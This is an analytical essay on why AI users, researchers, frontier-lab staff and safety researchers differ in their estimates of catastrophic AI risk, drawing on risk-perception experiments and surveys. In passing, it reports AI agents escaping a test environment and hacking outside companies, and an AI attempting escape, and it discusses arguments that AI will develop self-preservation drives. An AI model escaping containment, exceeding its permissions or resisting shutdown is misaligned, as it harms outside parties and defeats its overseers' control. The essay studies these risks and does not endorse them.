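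### Use, technical knowledge and the arguments about risk

Most people become familiar with AI by using it. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and help with letters learns what current products do well and finds that their mistakes are mostly harmless. This should make her less anxious about AI. But it gives her almost no information about whether people could control a far more capable system, so she has little evidence for lowering her estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

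Technical knowledge of how engineers build and train AI systems could move an estimate of their danger either way. A researcher who understands why a model makes elementary mistakes may doubt that its successors will ever escape human control, while one who knows how hard it is to predict what a trained network will do in a new situation may worry more.

Knowing the arguments about AI risk is another kind of familiarity, and people seldom gain it by using or building AI. One of these arguments is instrumental convergence, the claim that capable systems will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Learning the arguments should raise the estimates of people who find them sound, but it might also raise estimates for a worse reason. Hertwig and Wulff, in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, cite support theory,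 which predicts that people judge a danger more probable once someone breaks it down into its components. A warning that smoke causes asthma, lung cancer and heart disease is more alarming than a warning that smoke is bad for you. Reading ten scenarios of AI catastrophe breaks the danger down in the same way. This may correct the estimate of someone who had failed to imagine those scenarios, or it may push the estimate too high.

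A person can have any one of these three kinds of familiarity without the others. Someone who works on machine translation may train networks for a living without having read about loss of control. Staff at frontier companies have a good deal of all three, and many of them say the risk is high, so familiarity does not reliably lower people's estimates of the danger.

### What people learn when nothing goes wrong

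Gambling experiments support the idea that familiarity gives people false comfort. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) had 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choose between pairs of options. Half read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, one for each option, and each press drew one outcome from that option. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for real money.

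One of the six problems resembles a decision about a rare disaster. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among students who read the description, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. People who had read about rare events chose as if those events were more likely than they are, while people who had learned from experience chose as if they were less likely. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

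Much of people's tendency to underweight rare events arises because they stop sampling too soon. In one experiment, the median student pressed two buttons a total of 15 times per problem, or about seven times each, and an event with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven draws 48% of the time. On average, 78% of the students who sampled saw the rare event less often than its probability implied.

Later research has confirmed the gap but found it smaller. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap was 18.7 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and 7 points when both were risky. Small samples were the largest cause, though some of the gap remained when there was almost no sampling error. Fox and Hadar had argued in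 2006 that sampling error explained the gap, an objection that Barron and Ursino (2013) discuss in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*.

The dispute matters for AI because the two explanations call for different corrections. People who underweight rare events they have seen have distorted judgment, while people who have not seen the event may be reasoning well from a short record without accidents. How much such a record can show depends on how often the accident should have happened by now. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that a doctor would have to give 23,024 measles, mumps and rubella vaccinations to have a 99% chance of seeing a seizure that affects 2 children in 10,000. Even if the risk is real, a doctor who gives 1,000 vaccinations has an 82% chance of seeing no seizures, so seeing none should divide her odds that the risk is real by only about 1.2.

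The same arithmetic works for a researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Suppose she would have a 5% chance each year of seeing a clear warning sign in her own work if AI were heading for catastrophe. Ten years without one should lower her estimate to about 6%. If it has fallen to 1%, she has divided her odds by 11 when she should have divided them by about 1.7. If the danger comes only from systems more capable than any she has worked with, those ten years give her no reason to lower her estimate.

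Experience can also make people more worried. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, describes climate scientists as more worried about global warming than the public is. They have better information and more training in statistics, and some of them see the effects at first hand, in the Arctic or on Pacific islands. Hertwig and Wulff point out that South Koreans have lived through well over a hundred North Korean missile tests and largely ignore them, but reacted quickly to COVID-19, perhaps because an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, had frightened them in 2015. The effect of experience depends on whether it included the harm or signs of it. Most AI researchers are probably like the vaccinating doctor, while a safety researcher who spends her days making systems misbehave is closer to the climate scientist.

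### Choices and stated probabilities

The gambling experiments measured choices, but the disputed estimates of AI catastrophe are stated probabilities. The same person can overestimate the probability of a rare loss and still choose as if it were unlikely. In Barron and Yechiam (2009), *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, 24 students chose 100 times between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. They took the gamble 74% of the time, as if they were neglecting the large loss. Yet when asked how likely the large loss was, they answered 27% on average, though it had come up about 16% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 both overestimated the probability and chose as if it were low.

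The students overestimated the odds by a factor of 1.9, so an AI researcher who works as though nothing could go wrong may still state too high a probability of catastrophe. In other studies, people who sampled first and then made a single choice gave probability estimates that were about right. The students had also seen the loss happen repeatedly, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. The gap is therefore a good reason to expect AI researchers to take too few precautions, but a weak reason to raise the probabilities they give in surveys.

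Incidents may also affect people's behavior more than their stated estimates of risk. Weber argues that rare events cause too little concern until they happen and too much afterwards. Barron and Yechiam found that after suicide bombings, people thought the risk had gone down but behaved more cautiously. If people respond to an AI accident in the same way, pollsters who ask only for probabilities could miss much of the reaction.

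### AI experts and the American public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, is the best-known comparison between people who know AI well and people who mostly don't. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Between August and October, it also surveyed 1,013 experts drawn from a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Each expert had to live in the United States and confirm that their work related to AI.

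The table gives percentages of each group. The last four rows, from a companion chapter, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), show the percentage who were extremely or very concerned.

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56 | 17 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 |
| More concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |
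| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76 | 24 |
| Concerned about inaccurate information | 70 | 66 |
| Concerned about biased decisions | 55 | 55 |
| Concerned about job losses | 25 | 56 |
| Concerned about less connection between people | 37 | 57 |

The experts are much more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but they worry just as much about false information and bias. Majorities of both groups also fear that the government will regulate AI too little rather than too much. The experts are more pessimistic than the public about some things they presumably know more about. For example, 62% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Their optimism does not come from thinking that AI is weak, since 51% believe it would drive people around better than human drivers do, compared with 19% of the public.

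These results cannot show how much technical knowledge changes people's views. The 21 conferences covered business, policy, ethics and social science as well as research and development, so an "expert" here is not necessarily someone who builds models. People who expect good things from AI are also more likely to make a career in it. The share of men in the sample also affects the gap with the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, and the overall figure of 56% implies that about three quarters of them were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, and the gap with the public would have been about 33 points instead of 39.

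Pew's questions measured attitudes, not the probability of a catastrophe. A favourable attitude does not imply a low estimate, as the net optimists in the AI Impacts survey showed. The 56% and 17% figures therefore do not by themselves show that knowledge lowers estimates of catastrophe.

### Using AI without liking it

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), a later and much smaller comparison, gives a less cheerful picture of people who know the technology. Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 practitioners, most of them academics, and 212 members of the public. They recruited respondents in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people answer each other's surveys. Most respondents were European, and more than half were born between 1981 and 1996.

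Of the practitioners, 46% thought AI's present impact on society was negative, compared with 83% of the public. For the long term, 51% of practitioners and 77% of the public held a negative view. Only 33% of practitioners had a favourable view of the long term, whereas 56% of Pew's experts expected a positive effect. The two surveys asked different questions in different countries and years, but the difference is still large enough that neither should be treated as the opinion of people who know AI in general.

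The survey also gives some indication of whether using AI makes people comfortable with it. More than half of the public respondents used general chatbots in their free time, and 83% of the public thought AI was having a negative impact. Even if everyone with a neutral or positive view used chatbots, about two thirds of the users would have had a negative view. So using chatbots did not make most users like AI, although it may have made them less negative than they would otherwise have been. Working in a technology job other than AI made no significant difference.

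The greater optimism that Hilliard and colleagues report among regular users of generative AI is compatible with this, but it would also be expected if optimists take up the technology sooner. Neither survey followed people before and after they started using AI, so neither can separate the effect of using it from people's reasons for using it.

### Who knows the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured knowledge of the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew four machine-learning concepts and four AI safety concepts, and rated their agreement with nine statements about AI on a five-point scale.

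Most respondents knew little AI safety terminology. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, compared with 2% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well.

People who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning. Familiarity with AI therefore has at least two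 parts, technical knowledge and knowledge of the safety arguments, and these were associated with opposite attitudes.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI and economic growth, goes further, citing his survey as showing that experts' disagreement "follows partly from" how much they have encountered the main safety considerations. But the survey measured agreement with statements rather than probabilities of doom, and a correlation does not establish a cause.

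A handful of people probably account for some of the correlation. The averages that Field reports for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. They disagreed strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated (1.57 on average, against 3.27 for academics). If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, that difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.16, even if knowing the arguments made no difference to anyone else. Most of the seven came to the survey through a fellowship in AI safety, and why such people chose the field is a separate question.

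### Whether the arguments persuade people or attract the worried

Worried people may seek out the arguments, and this alone could produce the pattern Field found. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers are already worried about AI. Twenty of them read the safety literature, as do 10 of the other 70, and nobody changes their mind. A survey would then find that 67% of those who know the literature are worried, compared with 14% of those who don't. The arguments could also persuade some readers, who then read more while the unpersuaded stop. In that case the arguments would have a real effect, but the survey would exaggerate it.

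Field measured familiarity by asking about terms, which tends to pick out people who have stayed with the subject. Of his respondents, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI, which is much of what "instrumental convergence" means, but 63% hardly knew the term. At least 14% must have accepted the idea without knowing its name. Someone who heard the argument once, found it weak and forgot the label would also count as unfamiliar with it.

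Field also ran an experiment, which in principle could separate the two explanations. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants' concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance.

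Field's results don't show that the arguments persuade no one. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. In Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments, alarming headlines moved ratings by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and Field could easily have missed an effect of that size. Many participants had also had years to form an opinion, and they spent less than five minutes on the text. A more informative study would randomly offer some researchers a place on a course that covers the arguments and the objections to them in depth, then, several months later, ask everyone to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

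Even if familiarity with AI were proven to lower estimates of its danger, we would still not know whether the better-informed estimates are more accurate. Hilliard and colleagues attribute worry to ignorance of the technology, and Field attributes calm to ignorance of the safety literature. Each treats the knowledge that goes with one view as the knowledge that matters. Someone who reads arguments from only one side can become better informed but less accurate. For example, a parent who finds only websites about vaccine side effects learns true facts but may come to fear the vaccine too much.

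Unfamiliarity with the arguments could still be lowering the typical AI researcher's estimate. The AI Impacts survey provides little evidence of this, since in 2023 respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as the whole sample. But medians that fall on round numbers could hide a modest difference, and people can think about the subject without learning the arguments.

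## Why many builders of advanced AI report high risk

Much of the theory of risk perception predicts that the builders of advanced AI will be calm about its risks, because they know the technology, work on it by choice and grow richer if it succeeds. Yet some of the best-known warnings of an AI catastrophe come from leaders and employees of AI companies. How much weight those warnings deserve depends on how typical they are and why people give them.

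### What builders have said

Company leaders have given numerical estimates of the danger throughout the AI boom. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes the AI developer xAI, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%.

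On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). More than 1,200 people had signed the letter by 29 July (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories warned that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing it down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, notes that the letter does not state the threat to human survival, so that people with different views of the danger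 could sign. It also gives no probability of catastrophe, so a signature does not show how likely the signer thinks catastrophe is.

The statements made in September were blunter. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it could "kill us all" before the end of the decade. Within 90 minutes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, had publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, which means making an AI far more capable than people act as its makers intend. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts and those of seven other current or former staff.

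Later that month Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released video interviews with 12 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives two of their estimates, which the table includes with the others.

| Person | Role | Outcome | Estimate |
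|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Elon Musk | Head of SpaceX | AI destroys humanity | up to 20% |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment Science lead, Anthropic | Human extinction within ten years | over 10% |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | at least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | about 50% |

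Apart from Irving's, these numbers are less unusual than headlines make them seem. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and a quarter gave 25% or more. The comparison is loose, though. Hubinger counted only the death of everyone within ten years, so he would presumably give a higher figure for the survey's question, which is broader and has no deadline. Amodei's phrase is vaguer than the survey's and might include disasters from which humanity would recover.

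### How typical the warnings are

Nobody appears to have published a survey of a representative sample of frontier-company staff. AI Impacts invites only people with recent papers to its surveys, which excludes engineers who train models but don't publish. Staff who do publish are probably not typical of their colleagues. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, which proposes a collective pledge to stop work, includes a new survey of frontier researchers.

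Palisade concedes that its interviews cannot fill the gap. It approached people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews and released 12, only one of them with someone who had worked at Anthropic.

On the day the open letter was published, Andrew Trask compiled a rough count of signatories, using staff numbers from LinkedIn. According to his figures, which Zvi reproduces, 546 of 5,567 people at Anthropic had signed (9.8%), as had 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 of 10,219 at Google DeepMind (1.9%). The proportion of staff who think catastrophe likely could be higher or lower than these shares, because some worried employees will not have wanted to sign, some signatories may think the danger small but worth preparing for, and the headcounts presumably include salespeople and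 lawyers.

Among about 26,000 staff, a run of alarming posts is also weak evidence of how common such views are. If only 2% of them put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, that would be about 525 people, far more than journalists need for an article. Anna Wang, an Anthropic employee who previously worked at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view common among her peers, but she may have meant a particular group of them. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction, though he thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

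Other insiders disagree with the warnings. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown and that centralised control of AI is the biggest danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses doomsday scenarios as "sci-fi" in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

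Some companies also say little about extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (July 2025) found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed these risks in interviews, but the leaders of its parent company, Google, did not, and neither did the Chinese developer DeepSeek or its leaders. Beijing had told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, so its silence is no evidence that its staff are unconcerned about these risks.

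### Whether builders know something others don't

Builders may be worried because they have seen evidence that others have not. If so, we would expect people to grow more worried after joining an AI company, and outsiders to become similarly worried once the evidence is public.

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asks how far ahead a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to him as the private information available to an employee at a frontier AI company. His guess is about 2.5 months, close to the median answer of the company staff he has asked. Insiders' lead was sometimes longer in the past. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Competition has since pushed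 companies to release models soon after testing them.

A lead of 2.5 months would justify only a small difference in estimates. The median AI researcher's estimate rose from 5% to 10% in about a year, which multiplied the odds by 2.1. Suppose, generously, that new evidence caused the whole rise and arrived at a steady rate. Someone who received it 2.5 months early would then have odds higher by a factor of

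2.1^(2.5/12) ≈ 1.17,

which turns 10% into 11.5%. It would take far more than this to move a person from 10% to Irving's 50%.

The calculation probably understates the advantage over an ordinary academic, because Shlegeris talks to company staff all the time. He was also asking how useful the information is for making AI go well, whereas a single alarming discovery could change a risk estimate more than months of routine news. Some employees he knows have moderately changed their views of the danger after learning how their companies train models and deal with misbehaviour. Others told him the private information made little difference.

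Coxon's account fits the view that private evidence matters less than argument. He told CNN that he is frightened by the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent, not by what current models can do. That argument has been public since the 1960s. TechSpot reports that he had been at Anthropic only since July, after three years at OpenAI. A commentator in Fortune (2026) complained that he offered no proof or specific examples, and Coxon has admitted that he finds it very hard to convey specific scenarios. Outsiders can take his post as evidence that he is worried, but they cannot check his reasons.

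Incidents at the companies may have raised builders' risk estimates more than secret knowledge did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the hack of the AI company Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said afterwards that companies might have to pace AI development. One OpenAI signatory of the July letter wrote that recent events had shown that alignment needed more work than the company had expected. The breach was public by then, so outsiders had much the same evidence. But it had happened to the builders' own systems, and people recall and imagine an accident more easily when it happens close to them. Builders might therefore have raised their estimates by more than the evidence warranted, as people tend to do after a rare event, though nobody has measured by how much.

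Private knowledge may also matter more from now on. Shlegeris expects companies to become more secretive once AI speeds up their own research, because a leader with a secure advantage has less need to release its best models. Something similar happened in November 2026, when Anthropic redacted the most important data from a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Anthropic said that competitors could use the data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, and they concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. One sceptic replied that the report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate needs far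 more concrete evidence.

### Who joins a frontier company

People who worried about AI before they took their jobs cannot have become worried because of what they learned there. Amodei co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016 (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*), before he founded Anthropic. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, disagreement about the dangers of AI was one reason people left OpenAI to create the company. If companies attract people who already worry, Anthropic should have the most worried staff. Its employees did sign the July letter at three times the rate of OpenAI's and five times the rate of Google DeepMind's, but Amodei signed too, which may have encouraged them.

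Most recruits probably come because they expect AI to become very powerful, and not because they expect it to be dangerous. That is enough to raise their estimates. One can split an estimate into two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI).

Suppose an academic gives powerful AI a 30% chance of arriving in the next 15 years, and a company researcher gives it 90%. Both think such an AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The academic therefore puts the risk of catastrophe from AI arriving in that period at 3%, and the company researcher puts it at 9%. The gap comes from their different forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, not from fear, greed or complacency.

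The best available comparison of company staff and academics, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), supports the first part of this sum. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the others came from nonprofits and the rest of industry. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI will come to do AI research and so speed up its own development.

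Most of the company researchers thought the path to such systems was clear and would come through steady improvement. The academics' answers varied more, and several saw major obstacles. Only two of the 25 participants dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but those who were barely concerned about it were mostly academics. Field and colleagues say in their abstract that 20 of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) used a chart from the same study to count 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. The total presumably depends on how one treats the milder answers.

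Workplaces might also influence what people say. In the interviews, company researchers reported that their leaders raise these dangers and encourage staff to discuss them, while academics described the reverse. One PhD student said that a researcher who brings up an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. If both descriptions are right, some of the gap comes from worried academics keeping quiet, so it would be a mistake to correct only the company staff's answers for the influence of their surroundings.

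Participants disagreed about how the gap arises. One former company researcher attributed it to first-hand experience, since insiders had watched one argument after another about the limits of AI turn out to be false. Staff also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. Interviews done once, with people already in their jobs, cannot show whether working at a company changed people's views or whether the companies attracted people who already held them.

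The study is also too small to estimate proportions well. Suppose six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics had called the path clear. Even if the two groups held the same views, chance would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about one time in eight. Ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations or through contacts the team made in a training programme for AI safety researchers. Field alone devised the categories for sorting the answers, and Claude, Anthropic's model, assigned participants to positions for the charts. Krueger has also taken a public position. He heads Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, and told the Los Angeles Times that "we need to stop AI now". These limitations don't make the study wrong, and the team deliberately sought out contrarians. But the study did not collect probabilities of extinction,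 and participants most often raised concerns about concentrated power and rapid progress out of public view.

### Hype and favourable regulation

The explanations so far assume that builders mean what they say, which many critics doubt. Ghaffary lists the usual charges that warnings advertise how capable the products are, present their makers as the best stewards of a dangerous technology, and invite regulation that suits the companies already in the lead. Guerrero-Saade thinks catastrophe scenarios also help companies recruit "certain types of folks". Sceptics interviewed by Field and colleagues pointed out that the companies answer to investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. On this account, a builder's published estimate is advertising, and their real estimate may be much lower.

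If warnings are marketing, they should become more frequent when a company has something to sell. Hubinger's came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people read it as either a dreadful gaffe or calculated fear marketing. It was an odd advertisement, though, since Hubinger heads the responsible team and was telling customers that the company had no plan. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Anthropic also intended to warn investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This disclosure is weak evidence in either direction, because companies list remote dangers in share offerings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

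If the warnings were hype, they should also sound more alarming in public than in private. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers instead choose calm phrasing for the press but "express fear privately" (quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*). This is hearsay, and Coxon is arguing a case. TIME described testimony that is harder to explain as marketing. Unnamed staff told the researchers behind a report that one company was lax about safety to avoid slowing its work, and that another lacked the means to contain an AI that tried to escape. The staff gained no publicity, and their complaints made their employers look bad. But they did not state probabilities, so their testimony is evidence that the worry is sincere and little evidence of how high they think the risk is.

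The desire for favourable regulation explains some leaders' statements better than others. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has largely resisted binding rules and argues that America cannot pause because China will not, so this is a poor time for a company to seek protective laws by frightening the public. Altman's record gives the critics more support. In 2023 he urged senators to introduce federal licences for AI. By 2025, according to the November 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's assessment, his tone was more optimistic and he was telling lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Either his evidence or his interests may have changed. A chief executive's public statements about the danger are a poor measure of his private probability, and they could understate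 it as well as overstate it, because a company that needs customers and fears regulators also has reasons to sound reassuring.

The hype explanation fits ordinary employees less well, although many of them own shares. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would gladly give up his equity for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. The editors of Zeteo wondered whether Thomas and his colleagues would give up their equity when the shares went on sale. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged that sort of suspicion in her Palisade interview, noting that an AI company pays her.

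### What a resignation adds

An act that requires a sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than a statement that requires none. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a builder sincerely believes the danger is high. If sincere chief executives issue public warnings 60% of the time and insincere ones 40% of the time, a warning raises that chance to only 60%. If 5% of sincere employees would resign in protest but only 0.5% of insincere ones would, perhaps for attention, a resignation raises it to 91%. These figures are invented, but the point does not depend on the exact values. Most sincere people do not resign, but a resignation is still strong evidence because insincere people resign much less often.

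Coxon's resignation removes the suspicion that he was selling something, but it takes separate evidence to show that he has judged the danger correctly.

Nor do nine people who agree amount to nine pieces of evidence. Hubinger, Wang, Thomas and the others were responding to the same post, work in the same few companies and know the same arguments. The worried community is small, and Mother Jones notes that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI foundation's board in September and issued a stark warning of his own. When people's errors are correlated, averaging their estimates cancels fewer of them. If each pair of estimates has an error correlation of ρ, *n* people are worth

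*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With nine people and a correlation of 0.5, that is 9 ÷ 5, or fewer than two.

Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from frontier companies since 2023, out of a workforce in the tens of thousands. The small number of resignations does not necessarily mean that most staff are unworried, because pay, loyalty and the hope of improving matters from inside can keep worried people in their jobs. If the most alarmed employees keep leaving, a future survey of company staff could also show lower risk estimates even though no individual had become less worried.

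### Justifying the job

People who help build something they think might kill everyone feel uncomfortable about themselves, and the easiest way to relieve that discomfort is to decide that the danger is small. This motive would lower builders' estimates, so it cannot explain the high ones, and it suggests that some other builders' estimates are too low.

Another way is to keep the high estimate and believe that one's own presence lowers the risk. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not think his work directly reduced the risks. Hubinger says Anthropic is trying its best. Such beliefs may be true, but they are convenient, and asking only for the probability of catastrophe does not test them. The belief that most needs testing is that rivals would build the same systems anyway. Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem, and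 that they should simply slow down. A survey could ask staff for the probability of catastrophe if their company continues and the probability if it stops. The size of the gap would show how much of the justification depends on the company's supposed good influence.

For members of safety teams, the motive could also push estimates up, because greater danger makes their work more important. A few builders may feel no discomfort. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed people in Silicon Valley off the record, met someone who thought superintelligent AIs were more worth preserving than humans, though she does not think the view is common.

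### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a more general reason why builders might be uneasy. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems, he found that the people most confident in a missile's stated accuracy supported the programme and relied on its figures but did not produce them. The engineers who produced the figures knew how much judgment had gone into the tests, and were less sure. Outsiders, such as advocates of rival weapons, were also less sure. Uncertainty was therefore lowest at a middle distance from the work, a dip that MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

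The idea fits much of what builders say about AI safety. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July letter under the name Xerxes wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. People who know the tests this closely will be slow to call a system safe. Officials who want to win a race with China, and rely on the companies' products to do so, would be in the trough.

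This would also explain why an estimate like 10% need not come from fear. An engineer who has seen safety tests miss problems may not be sure enough of safety to give a very low estimate. Her 10% may reflect doubts about the evidence for safety rather than an expectation of any particular disaster.

The theory does worse with claims about what AI will be able to do. Company researchers produce that knowledge, so under the theory they should be less certain than others that AI will soon improve itself. Field and colleagues found them more confident than the academics. The theory could still fit if the academics counted as the sceptical outsiders on the far side of the trough, but most academics who study AI produce knowledge about it too. If the groups can be placed this freely, almost any result would fit. A fair test would ask the people who trained a system, their managers and its main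 customers the same question about its safety, and no such comparison seems to exist.

### What remains of the psychological predictions

The builders' warnings contradict the prediction that people judge a hazard to be small if they know it well, chose to take it on and gain from it. Hundreds of people who meet all three conditions have signed a letter about losing control of AI, and several have put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. The affect heuristic, by which people who like a technology judge its risks to be low, also fails as a rule for individuals, since the July letter opens by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future. The prediction could still hold on average, because the thousands of staff who have said nothing may be less worried than equally knowledgeable people elsewhere. Only a representative survey would show whether they are.

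The warnings are consistent with the prediction about dread. Lack of control is part of the dread dimension, and builders have less control than their expertise suggests. They chose the work, but they describe a race that no company can leave on its own and agents that have escaped their tests. On the psychometric account, people with so little control should dread the technology even though they understand it. Thomas says that he and his colleagues are scared. It is unclear, for builders as for everyone else, whether fear has raised their estimates or followed from them.

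## Affiliation and self-selection among safety researchers and academics

Safety researchers at nonprofits and universities have no AI product to sell, so they mostly lack the commercial motives that complicate AI builders' warnings. Yet their estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are among the highest of any group. One explanation is an affiliation effect, in which joining the field raises a person's estimate because she hears the arguments every day, her friends accept them and her salary depends on the problem being serious. Another is a selection effect, in which people join the field because their estimates are already high. Either could also explain why academics who work on other parts of AI tend to be less worried.

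### What data could separate the two effects

A single survey cannot separate the effects of affiliation and self-selection, just as a single round of interviews cannot separate them among company staff. The direct test is to survey the same people before they join and again some years later.

| Whom to ask | If selection explains the gap | If affiliation explains the gap |
|---|---|---|
| People about to join | They already give high estimates | They give ordinary estimates |
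| The same people two years later | Their estimates have changed little | Their estimates have risen |
| Applicants whom the field turned away | They are as worried as those who got in | They become less worried than those who got in |
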